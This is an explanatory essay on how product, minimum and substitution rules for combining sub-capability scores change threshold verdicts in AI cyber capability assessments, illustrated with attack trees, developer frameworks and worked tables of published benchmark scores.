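# How minimum, product and substitution rules change the verdict in AI cyber capability assessments

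## Cyber thresholds, sub-capability scores and the rules that combine them

An AI cyber capability assessment measures how well an AI model could attack computer systems or help a person do so. Evaluators usually test several hacking skills separately and score the model on each. Someone then has to combine those scores into one judgement about whether the model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

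Suppose a model scores 0.8 at finding vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit), 0.8 at writing code that exploits them and 0.5 at avoiding detection, and the developer acts at a combined score of 0.6. For an attack that needs all three skills, it is suitable to combine the scores by taking the lowest, which is 0.5, or their product, which is 0.32, and either way the model falls below the threshold. If any one of the skills would be enough, suitable choices are the highest score, which is 0.8, or the chance that at least one of three independent alternatives with these scores works, which is 0.98. The same test results then put the model over the threshold.

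### Thresholds and verdicts

A *threshold* is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards or other action. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* ties each of OpenAI's two thresholds, High and Critical, to specific operational commitments. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model, whether or not it plans a release. Both thresholds are described in words, so an evaluator who wants to use a formula has to choose the number that counts as crossing the threshold.

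A *verdict* is the decision that a model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that the evidence cannot rule out a crossing. Developers sometimes act before they are sure that a model has crossed a threshold. In June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. The commitments above are from the April 2025 version of the framework, which Constantin reported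 OpenAI was rewriting.

A developer that wrongly concludes that its model has crossed a cyber threshold delays a product and pays for safeguards it did not need. If the model has crossed the threshold and the developer concludes otherwise, it may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

### Why evaluators test skills separately

A *sub-capability* is one skill that evaluators test separately, such as finding vulnerabilities or avoiding detection. Evaluators also run whole-attack tests, in which they place the model in a simulated network and see whether it completes an attack from start to finish. However, a failed run does not necessarily show which skill the model lacked, and a model that fails every run scores zero even if its individual skills have improved since the last assessment.

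Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, used two kinds of test at Google DeepMind. Some of their 50 challenges confined the model to a single service or machine, to measure precisely how well it could exploit vulnerabilities. Others were network simulations in which the model had to combine reconnaissance, programming and manipulating services, while planning and adapting as it went. The team chose which skills to test by looking for bottlenecks, the parts of an attack that attackers find hardest. It drew on records of real breaches and on experts' estimates of what each phase had cost in past cases. If a model makes a bottleneck cheaper to get through, defenders know where to focus. Results can differ widely between skills. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model under test, succeeded in 40% of attempts in one group of skills and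 about 6% in another.

An evaluator who tests sub-capabilities separately does not observe the attack itself and has to reconstruct it from the parts. This requires a view of how the parts fit together.

### AND, OR and attack trees

A *stage* is a part of an attack that must succeed and that draws on a sub-capability. A *route* is a set of stages that is enough to carry out the attack. The stages of a route are joined by AND, meaning the attacker needs all of them, while different routes to the same goal are joined by OR, meaning one is enough. Within a route, OR can also join two ways of getting through the same stage.

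These ideas come from attack trees, an older method of security analysis. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top, breaks it into smaller goals joined by AND or OR, and continues until each remaining step is simple enough to assess. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. A thief can do this in any one of four ways: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for a faulty installation. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief must both listen in and get the owner to say it aloud. The analyst gives each of the lowest steps a value, such as possible or impossible, a cost or a probability, and works upwards to a value for the goal. The article made the method widely known, though Schneier had already described it in a patent application of December 1996. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès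 and Schweitzer, 2013) traces the idea to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss proposed in 1991, and traces those to fault trees, which engineers have used since 1961 to study how systems fail.

### The four formulas

AND and OR each have two common formulas, so choosing AND or OR does not fully determine the calculation. The table applies all four formulas to the opening example.

| Rule | What the attack needs | Calculation | Result | Threshold of 0.6 |
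|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | Every stage (AND) | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.32 | Missed |
| Minimum rule | Every stage (AND) | Lowest of 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.5 | Missed |
| Substitution rule, best alternative | One alternative (OR) | Highest of 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.8 | Crossed |
| Substitution rule, independent-OR formula | One alternative (OR) | 1 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5) | 0.98 | Crossed |

Under the *product rule*, the stage scores are multiplied to give the combined score. With scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, 80 out of 100 attempts get through the first stage, 64 get through the second, and 32 get through all three. This works if each score is a probability of success and the stages are independent, meaning that success at one stage doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Test results don't guarantee either condition. A score of 0.5 may only mean that the model solved half of a set of exercises,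 not that it has a 50% chance of success against a real target.

The *minimum rule* takes the lowest stage score. Mauw and Oostdijk's *Foundations of Attack Trees* uses the same logic to find the "minimum skill level" that an attack requires. An attack takes as much skill as its hardest step, and a goal takes as much skill as its easiest attack. An AI assessment reverses the scale because it scores the model's ability instead of the step's difficulty, so the hardest step has the lowest score and the easiest attack is the route with the highest score. The rule needs only a common scale, so an evaluator can apply it to grades such as "novice" and "expert", which can't be meaningfully multiplied.

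The minimum can also be read as the probability of completing every stage, but only on the strong assumption that any attempt that gets through the hardest stage would also get through all the others. In the example, the 50 attempts that avoid detection would all have to be among those that succeed at the first two stages. The true probability can never be higher than the minimum. If success at one stage tends to go with success at the others, it usually lies between the product and the minimum. It can fall below the product if success at one stage makes failure at another more likely.

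The *substitution rule* applies when any one of several alternatives is enough. It has two versions, one for each of two kinds of attacker that Kordy and colleagues take from Yager (2005). The first attacker tries only the option most likely to succeed, so the combined score is that of the *best alternative*. The second keeps trying the available options until one works, so the evaluator multiplies their chances of failure and subtracts the result from one (the *independent-OR formula*). Yager considered the second attacker unrealistic in most situations.

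*Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (Enoch, Hong and colleagues, 2020) uses three of the four formulas in one model. It multiplies the chances where an attacker needs several weaknesses in the same machine, and applies the independent-OR formula where any one weakness is enough. The paper's example network has three routes to a database. Multiplying the chances along each route gives 0.03, 0.14 and 0.11, and the paper takes the highest, 0.14, as the result for the network.

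Applying the independent-OR formula to those three routes gives 0.26, which is too high because the routes share machines. All three end at the same database, which the attacker has only a 0.44 chance of compromising, and two pass through the same first machine. If the attacker fails to compromise a shared machine, every route through it fails. Counting each machine once, while still assuming that the machines are independent of each other, gives 0.17. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) shows that calculating a tree's value one node at a time can produce this kind of error whenever branches share a step. It also proves that some pairs of rules avoid the error. The minimum rule combined with the best alternative is one such pair, because counting a stage twice doesn't change the lowest or highest value in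 a list.

### Why the order never changes

For any set of scores between 0 and 1, the four results come in the same order:

product ≤ minimum ≤ best alternative ≤ independent-OR

The product of the scores cannot exceed the lowest score, because it is the lowest score multiplied by numbers that are at most 1. The lowest score cannot exceed the highest. The chance that every alternative fails is the best alternative's chance of failure multiplied by the other failure chances, which are also at most 1. It therefore cannot exceed the best alternative's chance of failure, so the chance that at least one alternative works is at least as high as the highest score.

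Two rules can give the same result. For instance, the product equals the minimum when every score but one is 1. Otherwise, the gaps between results tend to widen as more scores are combined. Ten stages at 0.9 each have a minimum of 0.9 and a product of about 0.35. Ten alternatives at 0.1 each have a best score of 0.1 but an independent-OR result of about 0.65. The number of parts an evaluator divides an attack into can therefore affect the result as much as the model's test scores do.

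The order follows from arithmetic. It does not show which result is right for a given attack, or which rule is cautious, meaning one that tends to overstate danger when it is wrong.

### Disagreements about facts and about calculation

Two evaluators with the same scores can reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about how the attack works. In the opening example, one may think that an attacker must avoid detection, while the other thinks that the attack would be over before the defenders could respond. The second evaluator drops that stage and is left with two scores of 0.8. Their minimum is 0.8 and their product is 0.64, so the model now crosses the threshold of 0.6 under both AND rules, even though the formulas haven't changed. The disagreement is factual, so it can be settled by evidence such as records of past incidents, the judgement of experienced practitioners, or whole-attack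 tests with and without active defenders.

Evaluators can also agree on which stages an attack needs and still differ over how to combine the scores. If the attack needs all three stages, the minimum rule gives 0.5 and the product rule gives 0.32. Both fall short of a threshold of 0.6, but at a threshold of 0.4 the model crosses under the minimum rule and misses under the product rule. If the stages are alternatives, the verdicts differ at a threshold of 0.9, because the best alternative scores 0.8 and the independent-OR rule gives 0.98. To resolve these differences, evaluators need to know whether the scores are probabilities and whether success at one stage is correlated with success at another, rather than gather more evidence that the stages are necessary.

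Assessors who reach different verdicts are sometimes answering different questions. Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, point out that "What are the costs of the considered scenario?" has no definite answer until the analyst specifies whose costs are meant and whether the minimum, maximum or average is wanted. Those choices determine how to combine the numbers. "Can the model carry out this attack?" is similarly ambiguous. The minimum rule applies if the question is whether the model reaches the required level in every skill. The product rule applies if the question is how often a single attempt would succeed from start to finish, provided that the stages are independent. The wording of a developer's threshold determines which question it has promised to answer.

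## Reading a threshold as a set of requirements

An evaluator can work out most of a threshold's AND/OR structure from its wording, before testing any model. Writing the structure down at that point prevents anyone who later sees the scores from choosing the structure that gives the verdict they want.

The evaluator puts the threshold at the top of the tree and looks for the words that join its requirements. "Either … or" marks an OR, and "and" marks an AND. Qualifiers such as "hardened" (well defended) restrict which test results count. The evaluator will score the lowest entries in the tree, called its *leaves*.

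If a threshold's wording names no skills, the evaluator has to take them from a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they would attack and how. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a threat model should include, among other things, the tools, skills and resources that a successful attack requires and how capable the different attackers are.

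### OpenAI's High threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is the safety report for a coding model that, as a precaution, the company treated as having High cyber capability. It defines a model with this capability as one that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The definition gives two ways to do this, joined by "either … or". A model can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or it can automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Because the word "including" introduces the pair, a model that removed a bottleneck in another way might also qualify.

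On the wording alone, the two routes call for different skills. However, OpenAI also analysed past incidents in which attackers had caused severe harm by either route, and found that every one demanded the same three skills. The attackers had to discover advanced exploits, automate an attack from start to finish, and operate consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. With these skills written under each route, the tree becomes:

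(discovery AND automation AND consistency) OR (discovery AND automation AND consistency)

The two sides are identical, so the OR makes no difference. The tree reduces to three skills joined by AND.

This can change the verdict. Suppose a model scores 0.8 for discovery, 0.8 for automation and 0.5 for consistency. An evaluator who relied on the wording alone might score the first route only on automation and the second only on discovery. The better route would then score 0.8 and cross a threshold of 0.6. But if both routes need all three skills, the model misses the threshold under both AND rules, as in the opening example.

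The three-skill tree is therefore only as reliable as the incident analysis behind it. Past incidents show what attackers have needed so far, but an attacker with a fast, cheap model may be able to tolerate more failures than a human team. The analysis also covered only harm caused by the two named routes, so it provides no evidence about any other route.

OpenAI pairs each skill with a benchmark. It tests discovery with professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. It tests automation with Cyber Range, a set of multi-step operations in an emulated network. It tests consistency with CVE-Bench, which is built on real vulnerabilities in web applications. The company says excelling on all three is "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching High.

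Passing the benchmarks is "not sufficient" because they do not fully test the threshold's qualifiers. Cyber Range does not yet include defences and monitoring that could disrupt the model, so a pass does not show that the model can beat "reasonably hardened targets". CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and OpenAI considers flaws in these less broadly relevant to operations than flaws in operating systems.

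The claim that passing a benchmark is necessary for High needs separate support. Failing the benchmark rules out High only if the attack requires the skill being tested and any model with that skill would pass. A model that is excellent at exploiting operating systems but mediocre with web applications could fail CVE-Bench and still be dangerous.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced that the Astra model had reached Critical, states that meeting either of two conditions is enough to reach that threshold. The first is that the model can find and build working exploits for zero-days (previously unknown flaws) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

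The top-level OR clearly joins two conditions, and the wording has no "including" that would allow a third. Most of the difficulty is in reading the conditions themselves. The table breaks down the first condition.

| Words in the condition | What they add to the tree | What the evaluator must decide |
|---|---|---|
| "identify and develop" | An AND between finding a flaw and building an exploit for it | Whether the model must do both in the same run |
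| "all severity levels" | An AND across levels | Whether success with the most severe flaws is enough |
| "many" | A minimum number of successes | How many systems, and from what list |
| "hardened", "real-world", "critical" | Restrictions on every target | Which systems qualify |
| "without human intervention" | A restriction on every run | Whether hints or tools from the testers count as intervention |

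"Many" lies somewhere between OR, which one system would satisfy, and AND, which would take all of them, so the verdict can depend on the exact number required. Suppose an evaluator tests ten systems and the model has an independent 0.5 chance of success on each. The chance that it succeeds on at least three is about 0.95, on at least five about 0.62, and on at least eight about 0.05. The model would then meet a threshold of 0.6 if "many" means at least five, but not if it means at least eight.

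An evaluator should test the restrictions on targets and runs together instead of making each one a separate leaf. A model might exploit hardened systems with a person's help and poorly defended systems without it. If the evaluator scored "hardened" and "without human intervention" separately, the model could get high marks for both without ever having exploited a hardened system by itself.

OpenAI also summarises the threshold in looser terms, as a model that, with "the right tools and access", can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This wording would allow a person to guide some of the steps, which the threshold's own phrase, "without human intervention", appears to rule out. The summary also omits the threshold's reference to "all severity levels". An evaluator who built a tree from the summary would end up with a lower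 threshold.

The second condition itself contains an AND, since the model must both devise a strategy and carry it out. It also requires the strategy to be novel. Two evaluators who watched the same successful attack could disagree about whether familiar techniques combined in a new order count as novel.

The three-skill reading of High is also somewhat at odds with Critical. A model that met the first Critical condition would, as worded, also meet High's second route, since both concern finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But the Critical condition does not mention running an operation consistently, so a model that was outstanding at building exploits and poor at sustained operations could reach Critical and still fail one of the three tests for High. Since Critical is meant to be the higher threshold, an evaluator should check a model against it even if the model has missed High on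 one skill.

### Google's and Anthropic's wording

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has one cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the help a model gives an attacker, and Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI.

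In its basic form, this threshold compares expected harm with and without the model. It doesn't specify any skills or routes. To calculate expected harm, the evaluator multiplies the probability of each kind of attack by its damage and adds the results. Suppose a model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that costs $50 billion, and ten points to the chance of one that costs $5 billion. Each increase adds $0.5 billion a year in expected harm, so together they add $1 billion. The total would cross a limit of $0.8 billion, but neither increase would do so alone. The minimum, product and substitution rules don't add up harm this way.

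"At severe scale" could describe the total increase in expected harm, or it could mean that only individually severe attacks count. If an attack had to cause at least $10 billion in damage to be severe, the second reading would exclude the $5 billion attack and leave the model below the limit. The cyber wording also does not specify an attacker, whereas Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons specifies "low to medium resourced actors". A model that greatly helps a novice may add little to what a skilled team can already do, so the evaluator has to decide whose attacks to include.

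Elsewhere in the framework, Google says it sets such thresholds by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defining the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need. That suggests an AND/OR tree, in which a model needs every capability on a path but only has to complete one path. The published cyber threshold does not list the paths or the capabilities, and it is unclear whether one set is meant to cover every path.

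Google DeepMind's research could supply some of the missing structure. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) describes how the company analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks across 20 countries. From these it drew up seven typical categories of attack and identified the bottleneck stages. An evaluator could treat the categories as routes and the stages as leaves, but this would be the evaluator's interpretation of the threshold. Flynn and colleagues also found that existing evaluations often overlook how attackers hide and how they keep their access to a system. If an attack needs those stages, omitting them from the tree can raise the score under either AND rule but cannot lower it.

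Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Version 3.4 lists two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. Anthropic covers cyber offence in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts capabilities into tiers and which Anthropic uses to meet legal requirements such as California's SB 53. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports cyber results in a separate chapter from the scaling-policy evaluations. A reader checking an Anthropic cyber verdict should therefore start with the compliance framework's tiers.

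A developer can state a threshold's structure explicitly, as Anthropic's scaling policy does for automated research. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. In the second, AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The tree is (replacement AND competitive cost) OR (doubling AND automation as a cause). Evaluators may still disagree about whether a cause is "plausible", but not about how the conditions combine.

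A developer can also avoid needing a combination rule by naming a single measurement. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written by an AI evaluation organisation for a hypothetical developer, includes a cyber tier for models that can carry out damaging attacks autonomously for roughly the cost of human experts or less. A model must therefore meet both a capability requirement and a cost requirement. METR then turns the tier into one test, which a model passes if it solves, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The test sets a definite number but does not measure cost directly, so a model could pass it and still be too expensive to use in an attack.

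### Calculating from the bottom up

Once the tree is complete, the evaluator scores the leaves and works upwards. The choice of rules is formally called an *attribute domain*, which Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues define as a set of permitted values with one rule for OR and one for AND. Both rules must give the same result whatever the order or grouping of the values.

*Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) uses the example of a thief who wants a PIN code. The thief can either steal a notebook that contains it, with a probability of 0.07, or intercept transactions (0.95) and break their weak encryption (0.01). If the AND rule multiplies the probabilities, the second route scores 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.0095. If the OR rule takes the higher value, the top of the tree scores 0.07.

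This combination can be called *best route with product*. Replacing multiplication with the lowest score gives *best route with minimum*. The two can disagree about which route is best, as well as about its score:

| Route | Stage scores | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Value at the top | | 0.7 (route A) | 0.54 (route B) |

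The model reaches a threshold of 0.65 under the minimum rule but not under the product rule. An evaluator would also point defenders towards route A if using the minimum, and route B if using the product. Route A does better under the minimum because it has no especially weak stage, but it has one more stage at which an attempt can fail, which lowers its product.

For bottom-up calculation to be reliable, the AND rule must also *distribute* over the OR rule, meaning that the answer is the same whether a common stage is counted once, before the routes divide, or separately in each route. For example, a common stage might score 0.5 and lead to a choice between stages scoring 0.8 and 0.4. Under best route with product, counting the common stage once gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Counting it in each route gives scores of 0.4 and 0.2, and the better is still 0.4. Best route with minimum gives 0.5 both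 ways.

The product combined with the independent-OR formula fails this test. With the common stage written once, the choice scores 1 − (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.88 and the whole attack scores 0.44. With the stage written in each route, the whole attack scores 1 − (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.52, even though both trees describe the same attack. The correct probability is 0.44, because the common stage succeeds or fails only once.

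### Counting the same skill twice

OpenAI's High threshold is especially vulnerable to this error because its two routes require the same skills. If a model scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 on those skills, the product for each route is 0.32. An evaluator who treated the routes as independent would calculate 1 − (0.68 × 0.68), get 0.54, and conclude that the model had crossed a threshold of 0.5. But because both routes depend on the same skills, the correct figure is 0.32 and the model is below the threshold.

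Out of 100 attempts, all three skills succeed in 32, which opens both routes. In the other 68, at least one skill fails and closes both routes. The independent-OR formula wrongly counts about 22 of those 68 as successes through the second route. The error grows with every route the evaluator lists. Ten routes that all needed these three skills would appear to give a 0.98 chance of success, though the model would be no more capable. The formula's figure of 0.54 could be right for two separate attempts in which every stage had a fresh chance to succeed, but the two routes here describe the same attempt.

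Best route with product gives the correct 0.32 here, because taking the higher of two equal scores changes nothing. It can still give the wrong result when a repeated leaf sits beneath an AND. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues illustrate this with the costs of a two-part attack. Step *a* or step *b* completes the first part, and *b* or *c* completes the second. Steps *a*, *b* and *c* cost 3, 2 and 4 respectively. The bottom-up method chooses *b* for both parts and counts its cost twice, giving 4. The correct minimum is 2, because doing *b* once completes both parts.

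The same tree also causes an error with probabilities. If *a*, *b* and *c* have chances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, best route with product gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This time the error understates the danger, because *b* alone completes the attack with a chance of 0.5. Best route with minimum gives the correct 0.5.

The simplest safeguard is to list each route's leaves before calculating anything. The evaluator can then delete duplicate routes, along with any route that contains all the leaves of another plus some extra ones. This reduces High's two routes to one list of three skills. If routes overlap only in part, the evaluator should count the shared skills once. Suppose two routes both need discovery and automation, scored at 0.8 each, and one also needs a skill scored at 0.5 while the other needs a different skill scored at 0.4. Counting the shared skills once gives 0.64 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6), or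 0.45, whereas treating the routes as independent gives 0.49.

For larger trees, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use a binary decision diagram, a chart that branches on whether each leaf succeeds or fails. They prove that calculating values on trees with shared steps is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast for every large tree. This is rarely a problem for a threshold with only a few requirements. Three leaves have eight combinations of success and failure, which an evaluator can check by hand.

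Two stages can draw on the same sub-capability and still be separate leaves. If a route requires the model to find flaws in two different systems, the model may succeed on one and fail on the other. With an independent 0.8 chance on each, its chance of finding both is 0.64. If a single flaw gives access to both systems, the evaluator should count the 0.8 once. Labelling a leaf "finds a usable flaw in the first system" instead of "vulnerability discovery" shows which case applies.

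## The same scores under each rule: a worked comparison

Once the tree is complete, the evaluator needs a score for each leaf. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has published success rates for several OpenAI models in three categories of hacking skill. Applying the four rules to those rates produces opposite verdicts on the same model.

### What Irregular measured

In a *network attack simulation* challenge, the model must reach an objective inside a simulated network of devices. In a *vulnerability research and exploitation* challenge, it must find flaws in software and exploit them. In an *evasion* challenge, it must complete a task without being noticed by monitoring systems. Irregular hides a flag, an unguessable string of characters, in each test environment and counts a run as a success if the flag appears in the model's commands or output. A run that completes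 most of the challenge without producing the flag counts as a failure. Irregular runs each challenge several times and reports an average success rate for each category.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5.2-Codex scored 79% for network attack simulation, 80% for vulnerability research and 49% for evasion. Irregular retested it for the February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex system card, as a baseline for the new model, and the reported scores were 68%, 75% and 52%. The February card also gives scores for GPT-5.2-Thinking (100%, 80% and 53%) and GPT-5.3-Codex (86%, 72% and 53%).

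### The verdicts at two thresholds

The table gives the scores in the order network, vulnerability, evasion.

| Model and test date | Scores | Product | Minimum | Best alternative | Independent-OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December | 0.79, 0.80, 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, February | 0.68, 0.75, 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking, February | 1.00, 0.80, 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
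| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | 0.86, 0.72, 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The verdicts at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.4 are:

| Rule | Which results cross 0.5 | Which results cross 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | None | GPT-5.2-Thinking only |
| Minimum | All except GPT-5.2-Codex in December | All |
| Best alternative | All | All |
| Independent-OR | All | All |

Both thresholds are illustrative, and neither comes from OpenAI or Irregular. The scores are averages over sets of challenges, not measured chances of passing a stage of an attack, so a product of 0.31 does not mean that 31 attacks in 100 would succeed.

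### A repeat test that changes the verdict

Under the minimum rule, GPT-5.2-Codex missed the threshold of 0.5 in December and crossed it in February. Irregular tested the same model both times, but used OpenAI's standard programming interface in December and its own *harness* (the software that lets a model use tools and act on the results) in February.

In February the model scored 11 points lower in network attack simulation, 5 points lower in vulnerability research, and 3 points higher in evasion, its lowest score. The product of the three scores fell from 0.31 to 0.27, but the minimum rose because it depends only on evasion. An evaluator using the product would conclude that the model looked slightly less dangerous the second time, while one using the minimum would put it over the threshold.

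Three points is a small difference for a test of this kind. OpenAI reported that a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, took 22 of Irregular's challenges, 17 of medium difficulty and 5 hard. If seven of those 22 tested evasion, each would account for about 14 points of the evasion score. A model could then go from 49% to 52% by raising its success rate on a single challenge by about 20 percentage points. The uncertainty in such scores can be much larger than three points. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports a first-attempt success rate of 66.7%, plus or minus 15.9 points, on expert-level tasks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

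With a similar margin of error, an evasion score of 0.49 could reflect a true value anywhere from 0.33 to 0.65, and a score of 0.52 would have almost the same range. An evaluator who accounted for this would conclude in both cases that the evidence cannot rule out that the 0.5 threshold has been crossed.

### Two models in a different order

The product rule ranks GPT-5.2-Thinking (0.42) above GPT-5.3-Codex (0.33), while the minimum rule ties them at 0.53. The difference comes from network attack simulation and vulnerability research, where GPT-5.2-Thinking scored higher. The minimum rule counts only each model's lowest score, so it does not reflect these advantages.

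Neither rule puts GPT-5.3-Codex ahead, although it was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cyber capability. Part of the explanation may be that the models were tested under different conditions. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, with web search on, and told it to continue when it gave up or asked for a hint. GPT-5.2-Thinking ran in Irregular's harness. The gap between the two models' product-rule scores therefore reflects the harness as well as the model.

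GPT-5.2-Thinking is also the only model whose product crosses 0.4, and it would have fallen below that if its network attack simulation score had been 0.94 or lower instead of 1.00. A model that succeeded in all of 30 independent runs, for instance, could still plausibly have a true success rate as low as 90%, and at 0.90 the product would be 0.38. A perfect score distorts the independent-OR formula even more, because the result is then 1.00 whatever the other scores are.

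### When every OR verdict crosses

Under the two OR rules, every result in the table crosses both thresholds. The lowest best-alternative score is 0.75, so a result could miss under either rule only if an evaluator set the threshold above that.

These verdicts are appropriate only if one of the three skills would be enough for the attack in question, which is hard to defend for an attack on a monitored network. Irregular said in *Model Evaluation*, its account of the December tests, that the 49% evasion rate limited how far the other skills would carry over to situations where avoiding discovery is critical. GPT-5.2-Codex also solved none of Irregular's whole-attack scenarios, yet an evaluator who joined the three categories by OR would have put it over the threshold.

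If the attack does need all three skills, the evaluator can calculate the evasion score each model would need to reach the threshold, a product of 0.5. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.86 and 0.72 in the first two categories, which multiply to 0.62, so it would need an evasion score of about 0.81 instead of its actual 0.53. GPT-5.2-Thinking would need only 0.63. GPT-5.2-Codex, as scored in the February test, would need 0.98.

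### Later models under two rules

Evasion was the lowest score in all four results, and it has stayed the lowest since. The next table adds Irregular's scores for later models. Those for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI's system cards. GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because Irregular scored it higher in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* than in the later *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

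| Model | Scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.88, 0.73, 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.98, 0.92, 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first assessment | 0.98, 0.91, 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in the Astra assessment | 0.94, 0.85, 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.00, 1.00, 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The minimum rule shows almost no progress. Astra has the same minimum score as GPT-5.2-Codex had in the February test, although OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its Critical threshold and that GPT-5.2-Codex had not reached even High. OpenAI applied its safeguards for High cyber capability to GPT-5.4 Thinking, but that model's minimum falls below a threshold of 0.5. The product, by contrast, rises from 0.27 for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.52 for Astra.

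This could mean the tree is wrong. The first of OpenAI's two Critical conditions concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws and does not mention evasion, so a tree for that condition would leave evasion out. Astra's minimum would then be 1.00, and GPT-5.2-Codex's would be 0.68.

A few challenges may also be holding down the evasion average. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, and the two it never solved must have been evasion challenges, because it averaged 100% in the other two categories. If there were seven evasion challenges in total, Astra's average on the other five would be about 0.73. GPT-5.6 Sol, with nearly the same evasion average, had solved all 22 challenges at least once in its first assessment. An average near 0.5 can therefore describe a model that sometimes solves every challenge or one that usually solves most of them and never solves a few.

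The first GPT-5.6 Sol result also shows how rounding can affect a verdict. Its published scores multiply to 0.4994, just short of 0.5. But Irregular publishes whole percentages, so the 98% could have been anything from 97.5% to 98.5%. With the same margin on the other scores, the product could be as low as 0.49 or as high as 0.51, and an evaluator could not tell from the published figures whether it reached 0.5.

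### When the choice of rule decides the verdict

Sometimes all four rules agree, so the evaluator does not need to choose between them. The evaluator can calculate in advance when this will happen. The simplest case is an attack with *n* parts that all have the same score, *s*, and a threshold of *T*.

The minimum and the best alternative then both equal *s*, so the model crosses under either rule if *s* is at least *T*.

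The product is *s* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *s*^*n*. The model crosses if *s*^*n* ≥ *T*. Taking the *n*th root of both sides gives:

*s* ≥ *T*^(1/*n*)

Under the independent-OR formula, the chance that every alternative fails is (1 − *s*)^*n*. The model crosses if 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n* ≥ *T*, which is the same as (1 − *s*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *T*. Taking the *n*th root and rearranging gives:

*s* ≥ 1 − (1 − *T*)^(1/*n*)

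The model misses under every rule if the shared score is below the second limit, and crosses under every rule if the score is at or above the first. Between the limits, the verdict depends on the rule.

| Threshold | Parts | Independent-OR crosses from | Minimum and best alternative cross from | Product crosses from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
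| 0.9 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
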